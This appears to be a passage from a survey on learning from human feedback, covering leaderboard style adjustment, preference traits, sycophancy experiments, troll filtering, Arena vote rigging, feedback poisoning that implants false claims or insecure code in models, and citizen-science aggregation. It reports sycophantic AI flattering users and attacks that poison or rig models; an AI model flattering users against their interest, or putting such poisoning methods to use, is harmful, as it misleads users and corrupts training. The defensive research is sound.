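Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A is, and b is how strongly that difference affects votes. Fitting the formula to all the votes estimates b and the models' scores together. Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a lead of 0.41. If X usually writes longer answers, and the extra length accounts for 0.30 of that lead, then X's adjusted lead is 0.11. The formula predicts that X would win only 53% of votes if its answers were as long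 as Y's.

The rankings changed when LMSYS made the adjustment. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later also adjusted for the number of emoji and how positive an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that is based on votes cast inside a chat product and also adjusts for loading time. This is sensible because people may hold a delay against the answer they had to wait for.

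An adjustment of this kind can remove too much. If longer answers win because they contain details people need, part of the effect the formula attributes to length is really due to quality, and the adjusted ranking penalises models for being thorough. The researchers who adjusted for sentiment acknowledge the same difficulty, since better answers may also sound more positive. Votes collected in ordinary use can't separate the effects of style and quality, but an experiment could, by showing people the same content in a short and a long version, or with and without headings.

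In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. When the study replaced the single overall judgment with separate judgments of qualities such as accuracy, AI judges became noticeably better at assessing facts, but crowd-sourced judgments didn't improve significantly. A likely explanation is that people easily notice when an answer is short but often miss factual errors. If so, adding an "accurate" button beside the thumbs-up wouldn't help much.

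Developers can also tailor a model to such preferences. Around the time Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a different, experimental version competed on Arena. Findeis and colleagues gave the released model the prompts that the Arena version had answered and compared the responses. The Arena version was more verbose, more enthusiastic and more heavily formatted on nearly every prompt. A released model can therefore differ considerably in style from the version people voted on, though the comparison doesn't establish why these two differed.

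Correcting a ranking leaves the votes unchanged, so a reward model trained on them needs its own correction. One option is to include the style term while fitting the reward model and leave it out when scoring new answers. How much this matters depends on the data. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, preferred answers were only slightly longer on average, and neither length nor politeness had much influence by itself.

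### Refusals, jokes and provocation

A list of traits drawn up in advance can miss any that nobody thought to include. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, derived the traits from the data instead. For each pair of answers, they converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct each difference using only about four of 32 features. An AI model read pairs in which a feature was prominent and described that feature in words, and the researchers kept only the descriptions that were also accurate on other pairs. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

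The features correspond reasonably well to the reasons people give for their preferences. In one dataset, some raters had written why they preferred an answer, and 60% of their explanations matched at least one of the features found in the pair of answers, compared with 33% for features picked at random. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively right answers, so their results concern taste and judgment rather than accuracy.

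Refusing had the largest effect on Arena, lowering an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Markdown formatting raised it by 19 points, and avoiding sexual descriptions or roleplay lowered it by 14. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published dataset of rater judgments, showed the opposite preference on safety, with compliance with violent or illegal requests lowering an answer's chance by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets is therefore training on conflicting preferences about safety.

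A vote against a refusal can be reasonable, as when a model won't explain how to kill a frozen computer program. To tell such votes from votes for forbidden content, someone has to judge separately whether the request was acceptable. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They found that the refusing model was usually right to refuse and the other often produced unsafe content, yet people overwhelmingly voted for the unsafe answer.

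Movva and colleagues also trained a reward model on Arena's votes. On a benchmark where random guessing would pick the safe answer 25% of the time, the model picked it only 8.9% of the time. They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again, and the figure rose to 46.2%. Scores for other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly. The reward model had learned so reliably to score unsafe answers higher because the votes consistently measured what people on the site wanted from those pairs.

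Reversing votes overrules the people who cast them, so it needs a justification other than better test scores. Dangerous requests provide one, because the possible harm falls on people who had no vote. The case is weaker for the sexual roleplay that Arena's voters also favoured, at least when it involves only consenting adults and invented characters. The developer is then mainly enforcing its own policy, and it should say so rather than describe the votes as mistakes.

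A reward model can also learn the wrong preference from sensible judgments. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, even though three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the conversations and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. The raters were right to mark down irrelevant remarks, but a reward model trained on their judgments might steer a model away from sustainability even when someone asks about it.

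Some people vote for the response that amuses them. Movva and colleagues found that giving a flippant joke instead of a proper answer helped a response on Arena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. By Findeis and colleagues' labels, the funnier answer won 69% of the time on Arena and 73% in MultiPref, though humour differed in at most one pair in twenty. It won only 42% of the time in PRISM, where people were discussing subjects such as religion and abortion. A joke may suit a request for a limerick but not one for tax advice, so a developer should check what people had asked for before treating a vote for a joke as frivolous.

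Praise is harder to interpret when it comes from people trying to break a model. Liu and colleagues compared messages that led to praise with randomly chosen messages, using 1,000 of each from two chat logs. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both logs. In the examples they read, the researchers found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. In the Arena log, many of these users were attempting a jailbreak (talking a model out of its safety rules) and praised the model to encourage it to continue. A user who writes "Great, now the next step" in that situation is trying to get the next answer, not rating the last one.

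The quality of the prompts that led to praise depended on the setting. It was below average in the Arena log, where people come to test models. It was above average in WildChat, where people got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations, and the prompts were often specific, demanding requests that the model had handled well. The difference in toxicity was small in both logs, and the motive for the praise comes from reading examples rather than counting them, so these findings are a reason to check what the model had just done to earn praise, but not to discard praise altogether.

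People who attack models needn't be malicious. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed some of them for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* and found that their motives included curiosity and fun. Someone who enjoys finding a model's limits may vote carefully and honestly the rest of the time. Some methods of filtering out hostile users might remove everyone who has ever tried a jailbreak, which would lose those votes.

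### Three measures of success in a shopping mall

Chat logs seldom record whether an answer was useful, so developers often rely on signs such as a long conversation or a polite goodbye. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, tested whether such signs agree with what people say. They put a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, where it gave directions and chatted in more than 1,400 encounters. Its six styles combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. A method called Thompson sampling chose the style for each encounter, favouring styles that had worked well so far while still trying those with little data.

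The researchers ran the learning process three times, with up to 480 encounters each, and changed only what counted as success. In the first run, success meant that the visitor gave a rating of at least 6 out of 7. In the second, it meant that the conversation ended with a goodbye or thanks, and in the third, that it lasted at least two exchanges. High ratings were most common at normal speed, with a success rate of 63% for concise answers and 61% for detailed ones. Goodbyes and thanks were also most common at normal speed with concise answers, at 39%. But two quite different styles, slow and concise or fast and detailed, were best at keeping people talking, each with a success rate of about 60%.

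Song and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward determines what the robot learns, but another part of their trial complicates this. In 450 encounters, they had the robot choose styles at random and scored the results by all three measures.

| Style | Rated 6 or 7 | Ended with goodbye or thanks | At least two exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 42% | 27% | 41% |
| Slow, detailed | 40% | 29% | 51% |
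| Normal, concise | 63% | 24% | 47% |
| Normal, detailed | 57% | 43% | 64% |
| Fast, concise | 74% | 50% | 67% |
| Fast, detailed | 72% | 47% | 76% |

Here the two fast styles did best on every measure. The random encounters took place mainly on holidays and the learning runs mostly on weekdays, so the visitors differed. The learning runs also included very few attempts at some styles. When the goal was a goodbye or thanks, the fast, detailed style failed in all eight attempts in the learning runs but succeeded 47% of the time in the random encounters. Different visitors and small samples may therefore explain some of the apparent disagreement between the three rewards.

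The results still differ somewhat between measures, even in the random encounters. Visitors liked the normal, concise style fairly well, but it had the lowest share of conversations ending with goodbye or thanks. A developer who used one of these measures as a stand-in for the other would have misjudged the style. None of the three measures shows whether visitors found the shop they were looking for, which would be the natural test of a robot that gives directions.

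### Approval and benefit

People can also approve of an answer that harms them. *Who's in Charge?* looks for this in thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude. An AI classifier flagged conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead users to believe something false, leave a moral judgment to Claude, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations overall.

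The pattern changed when a conversation showed signs that the harm had actually happened. If users had acted against their own values, or adopted a judgment that wasn't really theirs, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". But if users had come to believe something false, the share stayed above average, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

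The low ratings in the first two cases partly result from how the classifier identified those cases. The signs it looked for often included expressions of regret, and someone who regrets following advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The high ratings are more informative, though they don't prove that people liked the disempowering part. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. The study found the same pattern across topics, so it doesn't simply reflect the kinds of conversation people rate highly.

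The study also tested whether training would magnify the effect, using a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude produced 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, and the researchers had the preference model choose from larger and larger sets of them. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen hardly changed. Anthropic's preference model therefore didn't favour such replies as strongly as the thumbs ratings might suggest, but it didn't reliably reject them either.

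Experiments can test whether flattery itself earns approval. Cheng and colleagues reported several in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their own good. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of it. In one experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a model that tended to take their side or one that didn't. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

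The researchers controlled which kind of model each person talked to, so this study gives stronger evidence than the Claude ratings do that a model's agreement can both raise approval and change people's intentions. A developer who trained on the participants' ratings would reward the model that left people less willing to make peace.

A serious reply to all this is that people may judge their own interests better than researchers do. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may know that they write badly under stress and be glad of the help. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to others, and that deferring isn't harmful in itself. The same reply applies to Cheng and colleagues' results. Repairing a relationship is often good, but some relationships are better ended, and people know things about their own relationships that a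 researcher doesn't.

The reply is strongest on matters of taste. If people like headings and short paragraphs, no expert can correct them. It is much weaker for false beliefs, because a person who has been misled can't take the error into account when rating the answer. It doesn't cover requests that endanger others, because other people's interests are also at stake. The users who regretted sending Claude's messages count against the reply even by its own standard, because they themselves judged the advice to be bad.

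A developer can test a reply that gives personal advice by asking the same people to rate it again after they have had time to act on it. If those who gave it a thumbs-up still approve a month later, the developer has little reason to overrule them. If many have changed their minds, the first rating measured how the advice felt to read, and the later one is the better guide to whether it helped.

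## Detecting careless, playful and hostile participants

Some participants click without reading, some are playing, and a few want to corrupt the model. In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Within a day users had got it to post racist abuse, and the company took it offline. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as a reason to expect hostile users of Meta's research chatbot. Meta's model didn't learn during conversations, and the researchers planned to train it on large batches of them, which left time to look for bad data first.

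In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to judge messages that the public had sent to BlenderBot 3. The crowdworkers rated 31% of the messages poor, for example because they were off topic or made no sense. Of the poor messages, 42% were rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all messages. Rude feedback can still be accurate, as when someone swears at a chatbot for getting a date wrong. The figures are also a poor guide to how people treat a working assistant today, because they come from an early research chatbot that many people probably visited to see what it would say.

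### Checking each label against the others

Researchers use the word "troll" for a participant who deliberately gives misleading feedback or abuses the model. To find out how well software can detect trolls, Ju and colleagues built SafetyMix, a test in which they knew who was lying. They started with messages that crowdworkers wrote and correctly labelled as safe or unsafe. Half were ordinary, and half were hard to classify, such as an insult that contains no swear words. They divided 200 messages among imaginary participants, about ten each, and changed the trolls' labels.

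A small model then learned from the labels and classified 1,000 new messages. Its error rate is the average of its rates on safe and unsafe messages, so a model that called everything safe would have a 50% error rate.

The filters all begin with the same check, known as k-fold cross-validation:

1. Split the labels into several equal parts.
2. Set one part aside, train a model on the rest, and have that model label the part it hasn't seen.
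3. Repeat this for every part, and mark a label as suspect wherever the participant and the model disagree.

Removal by example deletes each suspect label. Removal by user deletes everything from anyone with too large a share of suspect labels. Combined removal deletes everything from the worst users, then the suspect labels from everyone else. The table gives the error rates when half the participants are trolls. "Perfect removal" means the researchers used their knowledge of who was lying.

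| Trolls mixed with helpers | What the trolls do | No filter | By example | By user | Combined | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard | Reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Reverse 80% of labels on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Label 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
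| Unsafe | Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Submit only hard, unsafe messages and mark them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Combined removal does best or ties for best against every type of troll except gaslight trolls. Judging each label separately doesn't account for trolls' tendency to reoffend. Removing all of a user's labels does, but it also discards the correct labels that trolls provide.

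The filter also removes many correct labels. Against standard trolls, combined removal found 83% of the wrong labels, but only 54% of the labels it deleted were wrong. About 80 of the 200 labels were wrong to begin with, so these rates imply that it deleted roughly 66 wrong labels and 57 correct ones. That left about 77 labels, of which about 14 were wrong. Filtering therefore cut the share of wrong labels from 40% to about 18%, but removed nearly half of the correct ones.

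This trade-off is worthwhile when half the participants are trolls. When there were no trolls, the filters raised the error from 4% to 5% or 6%, because every label they removed was honest. Most products presumably have far fewer trolls than SafetyMix, so a developer should estimate how many there are before filtering this aggressively.

Ju and colleagues also tested a softer method on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3. It scored each message partly on its content and partly on the same person's other messages, which identified bad messages more accurately than scoring each message alone. But the test used a detector of offensive language, so it measured how well the method finds bad messages rather than dishonest ratings.

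### False claims that participants agree on

Against gaslight trolls, every filter that deleted or reversed labels did worse than no filter. A method that kept all the labels but blended them with the model's own predictions only matched the 21% obtained without a filter.

The filters failed because they measure whether other people's labels predict a label, not whether it is true. Suppose 1,000 people rate a model's answers, and 20 of them want it to recommend a useless supplement. Those 20 each ask about the supplement and rate one answer, and only five honest participants do the same. The 20 are 2% of all participants, but they give 80% of the ratings on this subject. A model trained on the other ratings learns that recommending the supplement is good, so it marks the five honest ratings as suspect, and deleting them leaves only ratings that favor the supplement.

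Honest people therefore have to outnumber liars on each subject, not just overall, and a small group of liars can easily outnumber them on a subject that few people ask about. In SafetyMix, the helpers submitted ordinary messages, so nobody had correctly labelled the kind of disguised abuse that the gaslight trolls marked safe. Removal by example found only 12% of the false labels, and 71% of what it deleted was honest.

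Removal by user had the highest final error of all, 38%, even though it found 63% of the false labels and deleted no true ones. Ju and colleagues don't explain this. One possible cause is that they chose each filter's settings using 24 further labels from the same mix of participants. If trolls supplied many of those labels, the settings that looked best were the ones that agreed with the trolls. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the settings using labels from people it has reason to trust.

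### Honest people whom a filter removes

People with unusual tastes, like trolls, often disagree with the majority. Suppose most participants disagree with the majority a quarter of the time, while a minority with different tastes disagrees half the time. A filter that removes anyone who disagrees on more than half of their votes will remove 2% of typical participants and 38% of the minority if everyone casts ten votes. With 100 votes each, it will remove almost no typical participants and 46% of the minority. More votes therefore make the filter better at singling out people with different tastes, even though they are not trolls.

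A model trained on the remaining feedback would overestimate how widely the majority's taste is shared, so the developer's attempt to remove one systematic error would introduce another.

Careful people can disagree often enough to look careless. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* describes a study in which four computer science students, given clear guidelines and unlimited time, compared answers to open questions such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement on qualities such as reasoning and writing style ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Filtering this data by agreement would have removed conscientious people.

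The study suggests comparing how participants rank whole models, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which model is better overall. This seems fairer to people with unusual tastes, but it needs many votes from each person, and Arena's early data had fewer than three per person. Asking for a written reason may also discourage careless votes, but probably some honest ones too. Filtering by agreement is easier to defend for questions with a right answer, where being in the minority is at least some evidence of a mistake.

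### Careless and rigged votes on Arena

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* also looked at how bad votes affect a ranking. Apathetic votes come from people who don't care and click at random. Adversarial votes come from people who want a particular model to win. Arbitrary votes are sincere, but the question depends so much on taste that they could easily have gone the other way. The paper argues that arbitrary votes are useful because they show that two models are about equally good.

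In one study, researchers replaced 10% of 55,000 real Arena votes with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one did not move. When adversaries supplied 10% of the votes, all three models rose by at least four places. Unlike the random votes, the adversarial votes all pushed in the same direction, which caused a systematic error.

An attacker can change the rankings on a large site with far fewer than 10% of the votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study done with Arena's developers, simulated attacks on a record of 1.7 million votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Moving a model from 129th to 125th took only 381, because low-ranked models had fewer votes to outweigh. The attacker could tell which model had written an answer 95% of the time, so hiding the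 models' names gave little protection. But because the site picks which models answer, the attacker would have needed about 206,000 conversations to cast those 3,127 votes, which is a lot of activity to hide.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found an attack that needs fewer votes. The Bradley-Terry formula fits all the models' scores together, so a vote between two models can also change the rank of a third. By exploiting this, they could raise a model's rank with a few hundred votes. In a simulation where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 votes raised a model by about ten places on average. The attack also worked when software had to guess the names.

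Both groups warned Arena in 2024, and both ran their attacks on copies of the data. In January 2025 the site knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking. It already had bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each network address, and a check that compared each address's votes with the usual pattern. It also removed repeats of the most common prompts and was adding logins and further bot checks. The daily limit is presumably generous, since the site invites people in its FAQ to vote as often as they like. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* describes an October 2024 test in which automated votes got past the bot detection. The researchers cast only ties so as not to distort the results.

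More recent work suggests that collecting more votes gives only limited protection against rigging. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and found that 2,000 rigged votes could often move a model up two or three places. The number of rigged votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Moving a model that far in a ranking based on 5 million votes would therefore take about 50 times as many rigged votes, but about the same percentage of the total.

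Fleisig and colleagues also moved models up by as many as 15 places without dishonest votes, by adding real votes from a subject or language in which the chosen model did well. Extra votes on Hungarian prompts, for example, moved one model from 33rd to 18th. Checking individual votes can't detect this, because each vote is sincere. Training data can be skewed in the same way unintentionally, if enthusiasts for one subject supply most of the votes.

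To prevent it, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight. Equal weights could create a new weakness, because a language with only 50 real votes would count as much as English, and an attacker could outvote its real users with few fake votes. Weighting each group by its share of real use seems safer, if the developer measures use by counting people rather than prompts.

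Close rankings can change without any interference, so a new leader is weak evidence of rigging. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, selected for their effect on the ranking, was enough to change the order at the top. Rankings based on expert judgments appear to be more stable. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) examined one based on only 3,355 judgments by 58 experts, mostly graduate students, and found it substantially more robust than rankings from public sites.

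### Ratings that implant false claims

Rigged votes mislead people who read a leaderboard. Rigging the ratings in training data, which researchers call poisoning, can change what a model tells its users. For some time, poisoning a model through feedback alone looked impractical. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), the first study to corrupt a reward model this way needed an amount of bad data that its authors thought might be unrealistic.

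In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) carried out the attack with much less access. In their experiments at MIT, the attacker was an ordinary user who could write prompts and rate the answers but couldn't write the answers or access the training system. They mixed this user's ratings with ordinary feedback data and trained 7-billion-parameter models, mostly with KTO, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers.

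In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 ratings came from the attacker. One set of ratings promoted the claim that an invented animal exists. The model picked this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. In another experiment, the model wrote code with a known security flaw in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Its scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the attack.

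Adding ordinary feedback didn't dilute the effect much. With 100 of the attacker's ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because ordinary ratings are about other subjects and so don't counteract the attack. Like the gaslight trolls, the attacker is unopposed, because nobody else is rating answers about the invented animal. Developers therefore can't dismiss a hundred bad ratings just because they are 1% of the total.

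The false claims were much harder to implant when the model had to give open-ended answers. At the usual dose of attacker ratings, it reverted to what it had learned before. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, the false claim appeared in only 16% of these answers. The insecure code was probably easier to implant because the model could already write it, and the ratings only had to make it more likely to do so.

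The training method also mattered. Under DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the figures were about 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended answers, far below 51%, although Hillel and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those under KTO. They tested no defences and couldn't examine the protections companies use on their own products. Commercial developers also combine thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other signals, which may weaken the attack. The study shows that one person's ratings can change what a small model treats as true, but not that anyone has done this to a commercial chatbot.

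### Comparing the defences

Different defences stop different people, so a developer will usually need several of them.

| Defence | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Bots and repeat voting | Groups of real people, or bought accounts |
| Per-user caps | One person who gives many ratings | One person with many accounts |
| Gold items | Careless clicking | Trolls who answer the gold items correctly |
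| Anomaly checks | Unusual voting patterns | Attackers who imitate normal voters |
| Delay before use | Sudden campaigns | Slow campaigns |

Accounts and caps work together by making an attack more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* puts the cost as

cost = (N / m) × cost of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of preparation

where N is the number of actions needed and m is the number that each account may take. Without any defences, the attacker needs one account, each action is almost free, and preparation costs about $440. If each account may hold only 100 conversations, the attack that needed 206,000 conversations requires 2,060 accounts. Refusing to count repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per action, or roughly $450,000 in all, although it would do little against a company that can easily recognise its own model's answers.

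Caps offer less protection against poisoning, because poisoning takes so few ratings. With a limit of ten ratings per person, the 100 ratings that promoted false financial news would need only ten accounts. Still, a cap is easy to apply and keeps the busiest voters from dominating the data. It also does little harm to honest minorities, because it applies to everyone regardless of opinion.

Requiring an account may change who takes part, because some people will leave and others will behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. Letting people take part without an account is becoming riskier as bots improve. Sarwar (2026), in *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies*, reports on large-scale bot interference in a consultation about banning disposable vapes, which researchers described as the first documented case in a formal public health consultation. A developer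 also has to apply per-person caps before detaching ratings from user IDs. Detaching them, as Anthropic does, protects privacy but makes it harder to discover later that 200 ratings came from one person.

A gold item is a question whose right answer the developer already knows. Ju and colleagues put one in each crowdworker's assignment and discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong. With ten two-choice gold items and a pass mark of eight, someone who is right 95% of the time passes 99% of the time, while a guesser passes 5% of the time. With a single gold item, half the guessers pass. Few members of the public will answer ten extra questions, and a chatbot where people type their own prompts has no natural place to put them. Gold items also can't show whether someone is honest about matters of taste.

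Reading time is an easier test of care. In the *RSI Arena* experiment, Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the visitor had spent enough time to read both answers, and they excluded browsers whose votes mostly failed this check. In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed. In the second, voters also passed 161 of 167 attention checks. These checks didn't remove the voters' strong preference for longer answers. A minimum reading time can also reject sensible votes, since a voter doesn't need to read both answers in full when one is in the wrong language.

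Anomaly checks look for people whose votes are improbable. The version in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* calculates how likely a user's whole series of votes would be if they voted like everyone else. It simulates many normal users and flags the real one if fewer than 1% of the simulated users have a series that unlikely, so it also flags about 1% of honest users. The check caught attackers who voted at random on models they weren't targeting, but missed those who followed the published ranking on those models. Publishing a slightly altered ranking helped expose these imitators but made the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

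*3D Arena* (2025), a site where people with accounts vote on computer-generated 3D objects, sets a much stricter threshold. It flags an account only if the probability of disagreeing with the community that much by chance is below 1 in 100,000. The site flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts, when chance alone should produce about 0.08 false alarms. Those 31 people do vote differently, but the test doesn't show whether they are trolls or have unusual taste.

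Anomaly checks miss most careless people on a site where the average visitor votes only a few times, so the low number doesn't mean that nearly everyone else was careful. If honest voters disagree with the community a quarter of the time, someone who always votes against it must cast at least nine votes before the test can flag them, and someone who clicks at random typically needs about 70.

Developers can also apply the check to votes rather than people. Min and colleagues discarded votes for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning according to past results. Rigging still raised the target by six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter could do more damage by deleting honest votes than the rigging does. If 25% of people sincerely prefer the weaker model's answers, the filter deletes all their votes, leaving a record in which everyone prefers the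 stronger one. Giving unreliable participants less weight is gentler than deleting their votes, but if the developer measures reliability by agreement, a group that repeats the same false claim will still look reliable.

A delay before training gives the developer time to notice a burst of similar ratings and remove them. BlenderBot 3's batches allowed this, and Arena now does something similar with rankings by waiting for at least 1,000 votes before listing a model. If those votes predate the model's public release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Waiting doesn't help if nobody examines the data, and a patient attacker can spread a hundred ratings over several months. The developer should use the time to check factual claims in highly rated answers against outside sources, especially on subjects that few people ask about. This can expose a false claim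 even when all the raters agreed.

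## Combining unreliable judgments with methods from citizen science

Citizen science projects, which rely on volunteers, also get careless and mistaken answers. They remove few volunteers and combine the answers so that mistakes cancel out. In *Assessing data quality in citizen science*, Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues (2016) found that volunteers typically identify species correctly 70% to 95% of the time, and that well-designed projects can match professionals. Professionals make mistakes too, and in one test, experienced observers flying over Alaska recorded only 68% of the moose known to be there.

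### Asking several people the same question

Volunteers on the website Snapshot Serengeti identify animals in photographs taken by automatic cameras in a Tanzanian national park. After a short tutorial, they choose from 48 species and groups. In *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) showed each picture to about 27 people and took the most common answer. This answer was right for 97.9% of the 3,829 pictures that experts had also checked. A single expert was right 96.6% of the time, because experts also get tired and click on the wrong species.

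The first few volunteers made the most difference. Accuracy was about 85% with one volunteer, 90% with five, 95% with ten and 98% with twenty. If volunteers who are each right 85% of the time made mistakes independently, a majority of five would be right 97% of the time, and a majority of ten over 99%. Actual accuracy rose more slowly, probably because people make mistakes on the same difficult pictures, so another answer often repeats an error. For very rare animals such as civets and striped hyenas, accuracy stayed low even with 30 volunteers.

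Disagreement is a good guide to which pictures an expert should check. Swanson and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0, when everyone names the same species, to 1, when the votes are spread evenly over all the species named. The combined answer was right for 99.8% of pictures below 0.5, but for only 85% of those above 0.5 and 71% of those above 0.75. Experts can therefore skip most pictures and still catch many errors. Project FeederWatch, which collects reports of birds at garden feeders, instead flags unlikely species and unusually large counts. According to Kosmala and colleagues, only 1.3% of the project's reports over three years needed an expert. This filter misses plausible mistakes, such as reporting a rare bird as a common one.

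Neither method catches an error that nearly everyone makes. *Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) had more than 100,000 members of the public sort almost 900,000 galaxies by shape, mainly into spirals and smooth ellipticals. It collected about 38 classifications per galaxy and kept the galaxies on which at least 80% of the vote agreed. Professional astronomers had listed 10,868 of these as elliptical, and the volunteers agreed on all but ten. But the volunteers also classified 1,676 galaxies as elliptical that the astronomers had left off their list, probably mainly because the instructions never mentioned discs. Astronomers hesitate to call a galaxy with a visible disc elliptical. More volunteers reading the same instructions would have given the same answer.

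Lintott and colleagues found another shared error by showing volunteers mirror images of some galaxies. A mirror turns a clockwise spiral into an anticlockwise one, so unbiased volunteers would have reversed their answers. Instead, the volunteers showed a significant bias towards "anticlockwise". A developer can run a similar test by showing raters the same two answers with their sides swapped.

### Teaching volunteers and testing them

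Galaxy Zoo required newcomers to classify at least 12 of 15 test galaxies correctly before they could take part. The researchers discarded all classifications from 36 people who had repeatedly classified the same few galaxies. For everyone else, they counted only each person's first answer for a galaxy. These steps removed only about 4% of the data.

*Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) continued to test volunteers as they searched for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them into arcs or multiple images. Such lenses are rare and few people know what they look like, so the project mixed in gold items, some with a simulated lens and some that experts had found to be empty. Gold items made up two in five of the first images each person saw, and one in ten once they had more experience. After each one, volunteers saw whether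 they had got it right, so the project could use the same images to teach people and measure their accuracy.

Kosmala and colleagues report that feedback of this kind improved both accuracy and volunteer retention in a bee identification project. New volunteers on Snapshot Serengeti averaged 78.5% accuracy, while most who had classified hundreds of pictures exceeded 90%, though some of that difference may be because less accurate volunteers leave.

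Training participants is harder to justify when a developer wants to know what people like. Telling a volunteer that an image contains no lens corrects a mistake, but telling a participant that they should have preferred the other poem replaces their taste with the developer's, which their later votes will partly repeat.

### Giving accurate people more weight

Galaxy Zoo's researchers first counted everyone equally, then gave more weight to people who tended to agree with the majority. They recalculated the classifications and the weights in turn until the results stabilized. The number of galaxies with at least 80% of the vote for elliptical rose from 184,743 to 219,326, and almost no galaxy already in the sample changed type. Part of this increase is automatic, because giving more weight to people who agree with the majority raises the measured agreement whether or not they are right.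 Lintott and colleagues warn that people can agree on a wrong classification, and say that the results need checking against standard observations.

Space Warps based its weights on gold items instead. The software recorded how often each volunteer marked an image that contained a lens and how often they left an empty one unmarked. It then used these rates to update the probability that a new image contained a lens each time someone classified it. The project expected about one image in 5,000 to contain one. If a volunteer marks 90% of lenses and 10% of empty images, their mark is nine times as likely when there is a lens, so it raises the odds of a lens ninefold, to about 1 in 560. Six such volunteers would have to mark the image before the probability passed 95%, the project's threshold for a detection.

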